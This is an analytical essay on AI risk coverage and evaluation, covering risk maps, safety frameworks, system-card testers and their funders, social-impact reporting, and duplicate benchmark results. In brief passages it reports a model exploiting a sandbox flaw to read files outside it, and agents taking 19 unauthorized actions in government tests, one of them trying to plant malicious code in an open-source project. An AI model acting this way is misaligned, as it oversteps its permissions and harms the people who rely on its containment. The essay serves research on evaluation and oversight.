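The MIT researchers used six documents to choose a classifier for about a thousand, which is a very small sample. They warn that their scores indicate only broad patterns. They use spot-checks to find misclassifications, and their systematic validation study was still under way when they published the current map.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports one consistent error, which is that the model tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they only contain governance-related language. This affected the governance failure subdomain so badly that an earlier version, the *AI Governance Map*, told readers to disregard the finding that it was among the most covered risks. Hung and colleagues still rank governance failure second by breadth. Their scoring rule is designed to exclude such false matches, but they also ask for more extensive validation, so the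 count of 267 documents is best treated as an upper estimate.

If the model's main fault is over-attributing coverage, the low counts for neglected risks are the most dependable part of the map. Over-attribution would inflate the high counts, but it is unlikely to produce a zero for AI welfare or a nine for multi-agent risks. The model could still miss a risk described in unfamiliar terms.

A smaller problem affects two of the middle counts. Hung and colleagues swap two definitions in an appendix, printing the one for cyberattacks and weapons beside "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and vice versa. This is probably a copying slip, since the labels match elsewhere in the paper. If the instructions to the model contained the same slip, the weapons count would be 160 instead of 112.

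The choice of documents biases the counts, and better coding would not fix this. AGORA is mostly American and mostly federal, and it leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, Hung and colleagues compared their counts with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 20% of the documents that cover fraud and manipulation mention the sector. Banks already operate under extensive rules against fraud, but AGORA would exclude most of them. The study also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

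### A stated intention is not a test

A filled cell in either map can overstate testing, because some companies promise tests only under certain conditions or name a broader risk than they plan to test. Magic, a developer of coding models, names four risks, but according to the table in *International AI Safety Report 2026* it calls for dangerous-capability evaluations only after a model crosses a threshold on capability benchmarks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research extends to energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company says its evaluations will for now focus on AI research, which is easier to assess.

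Companies may also carry out a promised test late or in a different form, which a matrix of their intentions would not show. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had replaced the tasks it had specified for testing autonomy. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic published these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk.

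Outsiders can rarely make this kind of check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the commitments of twelve developers so vague that it is difficult to tell whether the companies have kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score only 54% on that study's scale, triple the current median. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor emerging risks, and that there are no standardized external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks.

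Government documents have even less to do with testing. A score of 3 requires clear measures against a risk, but these could be reporting rules or penalties rather than model evaluations. Many of the 684 documents are also proposals that may never become law.

Both maps can also understate testing. Safety frameworks leave out most everyday harms, but researchers often test for these, as the catalogue by Rauh and colleagues showed for bias. Anthropic states that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. The loss of its cyber mark in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the company stopped testing its models for cyberattack risks. Its system cards are a better place to check whether it did.

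## Who ran the tests reported in frontier system cards

Anthropic kept testing for cyberattack risk after dropping it from its main safety policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September and has a 14-page chapter on cyber risk. System cards often show who ran such tests, so researchers can use them to trace the testers' funding.

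### What the 519 evaluations are

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator, and each evaluator to its funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so. The average card therefore cites nearly five evaluations by the developer and about two by anyone else. The paper describes outside evaluation as thin and finds that the same evaluators recur across developers.

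An average of seven evaluations per card is low. The abstract describes the unit only as an evaluation cited in a card, but it can hardly be a single benchmark, at least for recent cards, because the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's September card has headings for about 35 benchmarks. The coders could have grouped tests by evaluator or by risk, or left out benchmarks that measure ordinary usefulness. Older, shorter cards would also lower the average.

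The 68% figure also depends on the unit of counting. An outside evaluator usually contributes one report to a system card, while the developer may run dozens of benchmarks, so counting each benchmark separately would raise the developer's share.

The 68% also depends on what developers chose to cite, because it leaves out any outside report that no card mentions. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention an outside assessor without naming it, and in those cases nobody can trace the funder.

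### Who pays the evaluators

The outside evaluators get much of their funding from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance. Some evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help to test.

A comparison with chance is necessary because random funding also looks uneven. One common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

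concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Suppose ten evaluators each receive one grant from one of ten possible funders. If every funder backs exactly one evaluator, concentration is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If each evaluator's funder is drawn at random, concentration averages 0.19, because some funders back several evaluators and others back none. Now suppose one funder actually gives five grants, another gives three and two more give one each. Concentration is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. Random draws produce a figure that high only about three times in a thousand, so a statistician would reject chance as the explanation.

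Random allocation is a weak baseline, though. Few funders are interested in testing advanced AI, and their budgets vary widely, so almost any real pattern of grants would differ from chance. The finding rules out random allocation, but it does not show that funders influence what evaluators test or report. Comparing the concentration with that in other young research fields would better show whether it is unusual.

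The paper acknowledges that its network includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. True concentration is lower than it appears if the undisclosed money comes from many small clients, and higher if it comes from the same large companies.

Funders can also influence a test without paying the organization that runs it. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's task families, which the British and American government institutes then used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A map that links each evaluator only to its own funders would show those tests as government-funded and omit Open Philanthropy's funding of the benchmarks.

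Conversely, private donors sometimes pay for work that a government will use. In 2026 Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, funded FAR.AI and Apart Research to work on manipulation evaluations for the EU's AI Office. Apart's grant was $200,000.

Some evaluators depend on a developer without taking its money, so a map of funding would not show the link. Under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. METR relied on Anthropic for access to the model, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

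### One card coded by tester

The table below applies such a count to the September card. It divides the card's risk chapters into nine domains, based on the executive summary and section headings. It lists who ran each test, not who wrote it, and would miss an outside tester named only in the body of a section. The page counts are approximate and come from the table of contents.

| Risk domain | Anthropic's own tests | Outside tests | Pages |
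|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Trials with people, automated tests | – | 16 |
| Automated AI research | Measures of research speed-up, capability trend | METR's assessment | 9 |
| Cyberattack | Four capability tests, tests of safeguards | Further tests of safeguards | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health | Single questions and longer conversations | – | 11 |
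| Bias and elections | Political even-handedness, social bias, election integrity | – | 7 |
| Malicious use of agents | Coding, computer use, influence campaigns | – | 4 |
| Prompt injection | Coding, computer and browser use | Red-teaming | 9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Automated audit, honesty tests, monitoring of internal use | Incident that a partner reported | 52 |
| AI welfare | Interviews, preference tests | – | 27 |

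Prompt injection means hijacking an agent with instructions planted in the material it reads, such as a web page.

Anthropic is the only recorded tester in five of the nine domains and shares the other four with outsiders, so no domain has only outside testers. This is partly because Anthropic writes the card and decides which chapters it has. A domain that only outsiders test would be more likely to appear in the outsiders' own publications.

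The four sections about outside tests take up roughly 7 of the 149 pages, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. AI welfare, which Hung and colleagues found in no federal document, takes up almost four times as many pages as the outside tests.

Page counts are a crude measure of detail, because a long section can still leave out information a reader needs. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's next card, from November, and quoted many results from its biology trial. In one, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have triggered its next danger threshold.

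A better measure would be whether readers can check the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. Such a review should not count as a third-party evaluation, because the reviewers examined the documentation and did not test the models.

### Where the coding needed judgement

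For the entry on automated AI research, METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It then ran a small number of tests itself over ten business days, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR belongs in the outside column because it drew its own conclusions.

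The outside tests for cyberattack are listed under safeguard robustness, which covers whether users can get around the model's restrictions. Anthropic itself ran the four tests of what the model could do in an attack. A map that split cyberattack into capability and safeguards would therefore show outside testing only for safeguards.

The mark for misaligned behaviour has the weakest evidence of the four. During external testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The partner may have been testing something else, so a strict coder would leave the cell blank.

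The blank for weapons is the most doubtful. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Mythos 5, on 9 June, and two days later added a note about the contribution of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, to one of the biology tests. Anyone who had coded the original version could have missed that contribution. The September card might contain a similar omission, or it might credit an outsider within a section.

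These decisions change the totals. Counting one item for each tester type in each domain gives 13 items, nine of them Anthropic's, so the internal share is 69%. That is close to the workshop paper's 68%, but one card isn't enough to tell whether the paper's coders used the same unit. Removing the doubtful mark for misalignment raises the share to 75%. If Anthropic ran all of the roughly 35 capability benchmarks and each counted as an item, the share would be about 92%.

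A blank can also reflect a decision about access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after agents took 19 unauthorized actions during AISI's tests of earlier models. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards for these tests.

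AISI appeared again in the November card, for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's list of the card's sections includes one on AISI's testing, in the alignment chapter, and another on METR's assessment of AI research. A map based only on the September card would have shown AISI's temporary absence as a gap.

### The same evaluators at several companies

OpenAI names some of the same outside evaluators in its cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research. AISI also tested monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what the model does and writes while it works. OpenAI credits the same two evaluators in its earlier card for GPT-5.6.

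The earlier of the two OpenAI cards lists Apollo's work under "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on tests, and the later one lists it under "alignment". A map with narrow risk categories might therefore show Apollo testing a new risk, even if it had run much the same tests.

METR has worked with more companies than the system cards show. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. METR could publish this report without the companies' approval, unlike the summaries in Anthropic's system cards. But it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

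An evaluator that has tested earlier models can compare a new one with them by repeating the same task. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, based largely on the training contest it had also used in September. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, so the comparison may not hold for the version that Anthropic released.

Repeated testing can also expose a change that a single test would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening. With the external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests. Earlier models, also tested without filters, had refused more often, so SecureBio could tell that the model's built-in safeguards had weakened. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that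 refused every request.

SecureBio's work also shows why coders need to look beyond the cards. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, but SecureBio did not publish its own summary until 2 December. The summary also gives the test dates and model versions.

In principle, having one evaluator run the same tests at several companies also makes their models easier to compare, but only if the companies grant similar access. A tester who can read one model's reasoning for ten days, but can only send questions to another for three days, may find more problems in the first just because they had more access to it.

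The drawback of sharing an evaluator is that its mistakes can affect the results for every company. Suppose that models from four companies share a dangerous flaw, and that any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If four evaluators work independently, each on one company's model, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one evaluator uses the same method on all four models, and that method either catches the flaw in all of them or misses it in all of them, the chance stays at 20%. For separate evaluators, the real figure probably lies between these two, because they often use the same benchmarks and may think alike.

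More money for the existing evaluators would therefore improve comparisons but might not reduce their shared blind spots. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* argues for a wider funder base, greater transparency and stronger institutions to connect the different groups. More funders would help most if they paid for evaluators with different methods, since ten funders backing the same test would leave the 20% in the example unchanged.

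### Ordinary model cards

The 75 system cards are unusually detailed. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded every model card available in July 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where companies, researchers and hobbyists share models. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics.

| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
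|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk-related section | 64,116 | 14% |
| With substantive risk information | 9,668 | 2% |
| With a risk section not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Most of the failures were simple. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the site's template in place, including its request to describe the risks. Another 304,792 models on the site had no card. The share of cards with a risk section also fell, from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, perhaps because many newer models are modified copies of older ones.

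Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks from the cards and sort them into categories. Its extractions agreed with those of human coders on 90% of a sample of 50 cards, and its categories agreed with theirs on 84% of 50 risks. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. Their initial search relied on keywords, so it could have missed cards that discussed risk in other terms, but such misses probably explain at most a small part of the shortage.

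The comparison with frontier cards is limited because many models on Hugging Face are small or experimental, and a hobbyist's variant of an existing model does not need a 200-page safety document. Developers can also warn that a model "makes mistakes" without having measured how often, and Rao and colleagues found many warnings of this kind. The 2% figure therefore probably overstates the share of ordinary cards that report a risk evaluation.

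The two kinds of card also emphasize different dangers. In the cards on Hugging Face, discrimination and toxicity account for 44% of the risks mentioned, and technical failures for 37%. Malicious use accounts for only 4%, although it makes up 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI failures and abuses. Fewer than 1% of the risks concern an AI system pursuing its own goals, but misaligned behaviour takes up 52 pages of Anthropic's September card. Bias and elections share seven pages of that card, and Anthropic is the only tester recorded for either topic.

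## Who tests for bias, privacy, environmental and labour harms

Anthropic's September card recorded no outside test for bias, but outsiders often test the company's models for bias after release. Reuel and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied social-impact testing and found 29 third-party results on bias in Anthropic's models and 101 on hateful, violent or culturally offensive content. They found none on the models' energy use or on the pay or conditions of the people who label the training data. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by sending it prompts, but reporting on energy or labour usually requires information that only the developer has.

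### How the study worked

Reuel and colleagues listed 186 model releases by 54 developers, from 2018 to September 2025. For each release, they read what the developer had published at launch, including technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They also searched for later results, using an AI paper-search tool and keywords such as "stereotype" and "carbon". They kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, then added leaderboards and papers that team members already knew. This gave them 248 later sources, 211 of which contain only third-party results.

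They looked for seven dimensions of social impact in both sets of documents. In the table, each third-party result means that one source tested one model on one dimension, so a paper that tests ten models for bias adds ten results.

| Dimension | Examples | Release reports that cover it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, targeted violence, culturally offensive images | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
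| Financial cost | Computing power and infrastructure | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Environmental cost | Power use, carbon emissions | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Disparate performance | Worse results for some languages or accents | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias | Stereotypes, harmful associations | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | Leaks of memorized personal data | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and wellbeing of data labellers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

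All seven are properties of a model or of how a company built it. The team left out wider effects on society, such as inequality and loss of trust, so "labour" here does not cover job losses caused by AI. The team also excluded AISI, METR and Apollo Research, so the results don't show who tests for biological weapons, cyberattack or deception.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the documents on each dimension:

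- 0 for no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias;
- 2 for concrete results with little about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put its results in context.

The score measures how fully someone described a test, not how good the test was or how well the model did on it. For the two kinds of cost, the team also gave a 1 to reports with technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost, such as chip type and training time. The 41% for environmental cost can therefore include reports that never mention the environment.

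To check the scoring, two people independently scored 390 items, 140 from release reports and 250 from later sources. They agreed exactly on 85.4% and to within one point on 96.2%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. This is good agreement for a scale that includes a category as loose as "vague mention".

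### What developers report at release

Across 186 release reports and seven dimensions, 873 of the 1,302 scores (67%) are 0. At least ten of the 54 developers, including xAI and the Chinese company Tencent, reported nothing on any dimension. Data and moderation labour is the least covered dimension, addressed in 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%). The November 2025 preprint gave 12.12%, which readers may still see quoted.

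Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined over time, particularly on environmental impact and bias. Their quarterly averages, combined here by year, support this more strongly for environmental impact than for bias.

| Release date | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
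| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

Much of the decline in environmental reporting had happened by the third quarter of 2023, although the paper dates it to the period after that quarter. The average fell from 1.43 in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.50 in the third quarter of 2023, recovered to 0.79 at the end of 2024, and then fell again. Bias reporting rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest level since early 2023, although that quarter had only 11 releases.

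These averages also depend on which developers released models. A year with many releases from secretive companies will look worse than the year before, even if no company has changed how much it discloses. Comparing a developer's newer models with its older ones avoids this problem. In the preprint, Reuel and colleagues gave Meta's first three language models in the dataset a 3 for bias, but gave Llama 4, from April 2025, only a 1. Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, scored 3 on five dimensions, including labour, while Gemini 2.5, from 2025, scored 3 only on privacy.

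Meta and Anthropic are exceptions to the trend. Meta still scored 3 for environmental cost with Llama 4, and Anthropic's score could not fall because it was 0 throughout.

Two other studies found that environmental disclosure had declined over time. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found this decline across 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. It found that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published an estimate of its training energy in 2024 (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) but not in 2025. The index's average score also fell from 58 to 40, but this is weaker evidence because the team had changed both the questions and the list of companies.

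### What the 0.77 and the 2.64 cover

The study's main comparison is between average scores for detail, which were 0.77 for first-party reporting and 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The average for academia is also 0.77, but by coincidence. That figure covers release reports for eight models that academics built and excludes academics' tests of other people's models. On the same basis, industry and non-profit developers average 0.56 and government developers 0.36.

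The headline 0.77 covers about 1,500 first-party results, including some that developers published after launch. The 186 release reports alone average about 0.56.

A larger problem is that the dataset treats missing information differently for developers and third parties. A developer's report that omits privacy gets a 0 for it, but when no outsider has tested a model for privacy, there is no source to score, so nothing enters the third-party average.

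This kind of selection can create a gap by itself. Suppose developers report privacy tests for three of ten models, outsiders test three of the ten, and all six write-ups score 2. The developers average 0.6 because their seven reports without privacy tests count as zeros. The outsiders average 2.0, although they tested as many models and described their work equally well.

Removing the developers' zeros makes the comparison fairer. In the next table, the developers' columns come from the paper's quarterly averages and its counts of missing reports. The outsiders' column is an approximation based on the preprint's regional averages.

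| Dimension | Developers, all release reports | Developers, only where they report something | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Sensitive content | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Disparate performance | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Environmental cost | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Financial cost | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.1 | 1.5 | – |
| All | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.64 |

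More than half of the gap in detail between outsiders and companies disappears. Companies give slightly more detail on financial cost, since outsiders can usually only estimate what a company spent. Outsiders still give more detail on the other five dimensions that both cover.

Developers' later reports are also useful to compare with third-party results, because both entered the dataset only when someone found an evaluation. The published totals imply that the roughly 200 results from these later reports average about 2. Reuel and colleagues also noticed that these reports tend to be fuller than those at launch. But they can arrive late. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, when many people had already chosen to use it.

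Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the peer-review filter. Reviewers expect authors to describe their methods, and a full description earns a 3. The team didn't apply this filter to developers, so their blog posts and press releases counted too. A few thorough papers can also strongly affect the third-party average, because all 2,719 results came from about 230 sources, an average of nearly 12 each. Half of those results concern sensitive content, which has well-established tests.

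The paper's statistical model does not remove the selection problem. It is a Bayesian ordinal regression, which suits scores that have an order but not necessarily equal steps. In the standard form of such a model, each result has an underlying level of detail, *η*, and thresholds *c* separate one score from the next:

log odds of scoring above *m* = *η* − *c*ₘ

Here *η* depends on the developer, its country and region, the type of organization, whether the model's weights are public, the year, and whether the result is first-party. The first-party effect on bias is −3.64, so the odds of exceeding any given score are about 38 times lower for a developer's own results (e^3.64 ≈ 38). The effect ranges from −2.22 to −4.66 across six dimensions. These adjustments account for some developers disclosing more than others, but the model still compares developers that reported nothing with outsiders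 who, by definition, had something to report.

The text reports the gap on all seven dimensions, but the main regression supports only six. The exception is labour, which has no third-party results and an estimated effect of −0.03 (95% interval −3.14 to 2.44).

It would be better to check whether any outsider had tested each model on each dimension. The paper's figures for individual developers come closer to this, because they count a dimension with no third-party results as 0. Outsiders average 1.66 on Anthropic's models, against 0.51 for Anthropic itself, but for G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, outsiders average 0.43 and the company 0.86. Outside evaluators do seem to provide more detail on well-known models, but the 2.64 figure doesn't show how many models they have tested.

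### Where outsiders look, and what they can see

Most third-party results concern well-known models. In the preprint, 1,566 results, or 69% of the total, were for North American models, and 399 were for East Asian models, most of them Chinese. Models from OpenAI and Meta together accounted for about 42%. Models from the Middle East and North Africa had 22 results, and those from South and Central Asia had four.

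Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to popularity, and they acknowledge that their choice of models favoured visible ones. Dividing the preprint's counts by the number of releases from each region gives about 17 results per North American release, 9 per European release and 7 per East Asian release. Chinese models therefore have many test results partly because there are so many of these models, though each has fewer results on average than a European model.

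The type of harm also limits what outsiders can test. Bias, sensitive content and disparate performance appear in a model's outputs, so an evaluator can test for them with only ordinary access, for example by asking the same question in twenty languages and comparing the answers. These three dimensions account for 82% of third-party results. The catalogue by Rauh and colleagues had a similar skew.

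Evaluators cannot tell from a model's answers how much electricity the company used in training, what the training cost, or what it paid its labellers. To assess labour harms, they would need to know how many people did which tasks and in which countries. Even the developer may lack some of the environmental data. One interviewee at a non-profit that builds models said that some providers of computing power will not disclose a data centre's zip code, and without the location it is hard to estimate the environmental impact of the energy used.

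Outsiders can still estimate emissions that developers don't disclose. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimated training emissions for models on Hugging Face, where fewer than 0.2% of models disclose any environmental footprint. It filled in missing details with industry or regional averages. For 292 models whose developers had disclosed emissions, about 74% of the estimates fell between half and twice the disclosed figure, and 82% were within a factor of three.

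That is accurate enough to tell a small model's footprint from one a hundred times larger, but not to check whether a company has cut its emissions by a third. The 292 models also come from developers who chose to disclose and may have documented their training better than most. The method is probably less reliable for a closed model whose developer keeps its size, hardware and training time secret.

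There is no comparable workaround for labour harms. Journalists and unions can interview data workers, but Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluation that linked working conditions to a particular model. For their index, Wan and colleagues ask companies how they pay the people who generate training data, where those people live and what protections they have. Most companies could answer from their own contracts, without designing a new test.

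### Why developers leave results out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people to find out why developers report so little. They call these developer interviews in their abstract, but only five of the interviewees worked for companies. Two worked for non-profits, two were academics and one was at a civil society organization. Seven were in the United States. The team recruited them through professional contacts and then through interviewees' recommendations.

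The interviewers showed people charts of the reporting trends and asked them to explain the trends. The answers are therefore informed opinions about why reporting declined, and cannot confirm that it did. One of the researchers chose which quotations to publish. Even so, several interviewees gave explanations that reflect badly on their own industry, which makes the answers more believable.

Some of them described a lack of methods. An employee of a for-profit company said that most social impacts have no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. An academic said that bias depends so heavily on context that existing tests miss many kinds of it. An employee of a start-up said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. This may help explain why it gets the most attention.

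Others described a lack of incentives. A company employee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that their company downplayed it. The same person said evaluations often happen only when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. The academic who described bias as contextual also thought companies focus on toxic content because it fits their existing idea of reputational risk.

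Reuel and colleagues put privacy and labour in the first group because, they say, reliable methods are missing. They put environmental impact in the second group, since developers used to report it and so evidently can.

Their own data make that second judgement doubtful. Outsiders have published 162 results on privacy, with an average score of about 2.5, and they would not have published such detailed results if nobody knew how to measure it. Researchers can test, for example, whether a model repeats personal data from its training set, or whether an attacker can work out that a particular record was in it. These methods have weaknesses and take work to adapt to new models, but they are available to any developer.

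The case is similar for labour. Fifteen release reports included some information on it, and PaLM 2's scored a 3. The paper's appendix lists three existing sets of standards for judging the treatment of data workers, including one from the Oxford Internet Institute. Disclosing moderators' pay requires no new research, although measuring the psychological harm to them may well require some.

Bias is harder to classify. Outsiders report on it in detail, so developers could run the same tests, and Meta and Google used to report more on it at launch. But if the academic interviewee is right that these tests miss much of what matters, returning to that level of reporting would fill the cell in a map without showing whether the model is biased.

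The distinction affects what a funder or government should do about each gap. Paying for new benchmarks would help with bias in particular contexts, but it would not persuade a company to disclose its energy use. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard reporting templates, shared tools for reporting energy use, and safe harbours, which would protect companies that report in good faith. A safe harbour might reassure a company that fears a lawsuit, but it would do less for one that fears bad publicity, which was the interviewee's worry about environmental reporting. For energy and labour, a legal duty to disclose fits the interview evidence better, because it would also apply to a company's competitors.

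## How often two organizations report the same benchmark result

Reuel and colleagues recorded which models outsiders had tested for bias or privacy, but two papers on bias may use entirely different questions. Finding out whether two organizations have run the same test requires comparing individual benchmark scores. *Evaluation Cards* does this for public results. Its June 2026 release covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the release, only one party had reported a score.

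The project runs no tests itself. It belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit EleutherAI.

### How the database finds repeats

The first step is collecting scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the repository that supplies them and its shared file format. Contributors upload some results directly, and software extracts others from papers, leaderboards and the logs of common testing tools. One source often holds several scores. For example, a record from HELM, Stanford's test suite, contains five benchmark scores for GPT-4o and their average. The software splits this record into six results and labels the average as a summary so it isn't mistaken for a sixth benchmark.

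The software then tries to give every model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule) a standard name. It first looks for the exact spelling in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" all match. If that fails too, it removes a few known endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model. Names that still don't match stay unchanged in the database, and the software lists them for a person to review.

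Each score is also labeled with the organization that supplied it and that organization's self-reported relationship to the developer (first-party, third-party or collaborative).

Finally, the software groups the scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. It flags a group when

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05

On a scale from 0 to 100, a gap of more than five points triggers the flag.

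### What a naming error does to the map

Every Eval Ever lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, as separate entries among its most-tested models. Suppose organization A used the first spelling and organization B the second, and they reported results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

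| Name in the record | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | A | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | B | B |

Because of two hyphens, the table appears to list two models, with one gap and no repeats. Once the software merges the rows, the table has one model with no gap, and two organizations have reported its MMLU-Pro score.

Merging different versions of a model under one name can cause the opposite error. *Evaluation Cards* files a November 2024 version of GPT-4o under plain "GPT-4o" and keeps the date as a separate label. Unless a reader checks the labels, two organizations that tested different versions can appear to have repeated each other's work.

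The team checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software had handled 98.3% of the models correctly, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. If errors were independent, both reports of a repeated benchmark would get the right name about 60% of the time (0.774²). Correcting for this would raise the share of pairs with several reporters from 1.8% to about 3%, so naming errors alone are unlikely to overturn the main finding. The real effect could be smaller, because popular benchmarks probably have better alias lists than obscure ones. But the team had refined its rules on the same data, so the software may make more errors on new names.

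### Most pairs have one reporter

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs with a reported score, 98.2% have a single reporter and about 900 have more than one. There are about 3.7 million possible pairs, and 98.7% of them have no reported score. With so few pairs scored, overlap would be rare even if organizations chose what to test without knowing about each other's work.

Repeats are much more common on popular benchmarks. Eight organizations reported MMLU-Pro results for 401 models in total, and 166 of these (41.4%) had scores from at least two organizations. MMLU-Pro may account for nearly a fifth of the repeated pairs in the database. Testers also favour the same few developers. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results in Every Eval Ever.

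The paper doesn't make entirely clear what counts as a party. Its formula defines parties by their relationship to the developer, so two outside testers would count as one. But only 180 pairs have scores from both a developer and an outsider, far fewer than 900, so the 98.2% figure appears to count organizations instead.

The organization recorded as reporting a score may be the website that supplied it rather than the team that ran the test. The database Every Eval Ever attributes 71% of its results to alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. If *Evaluation Cards* treats alphaXiv as the reporter, two university teams that tested the same model could count as one party. Conversely, if LLM Stats, a leaderboard aggregator that also supplies results, republishes a developer's score, the database may show two reporters for a single test.

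The June release also seems to be missing part of the repository it draws on. Every Eval Ever held more than 200,000 results in May, about twice as many as *Evaluation Cards* had a month later. Some pairs with only one reporter in *Evaluation Cards* may have a second in Every Eval Ever.

### When reporters disagree

In 181 groups, several organizations reported scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. The scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%).

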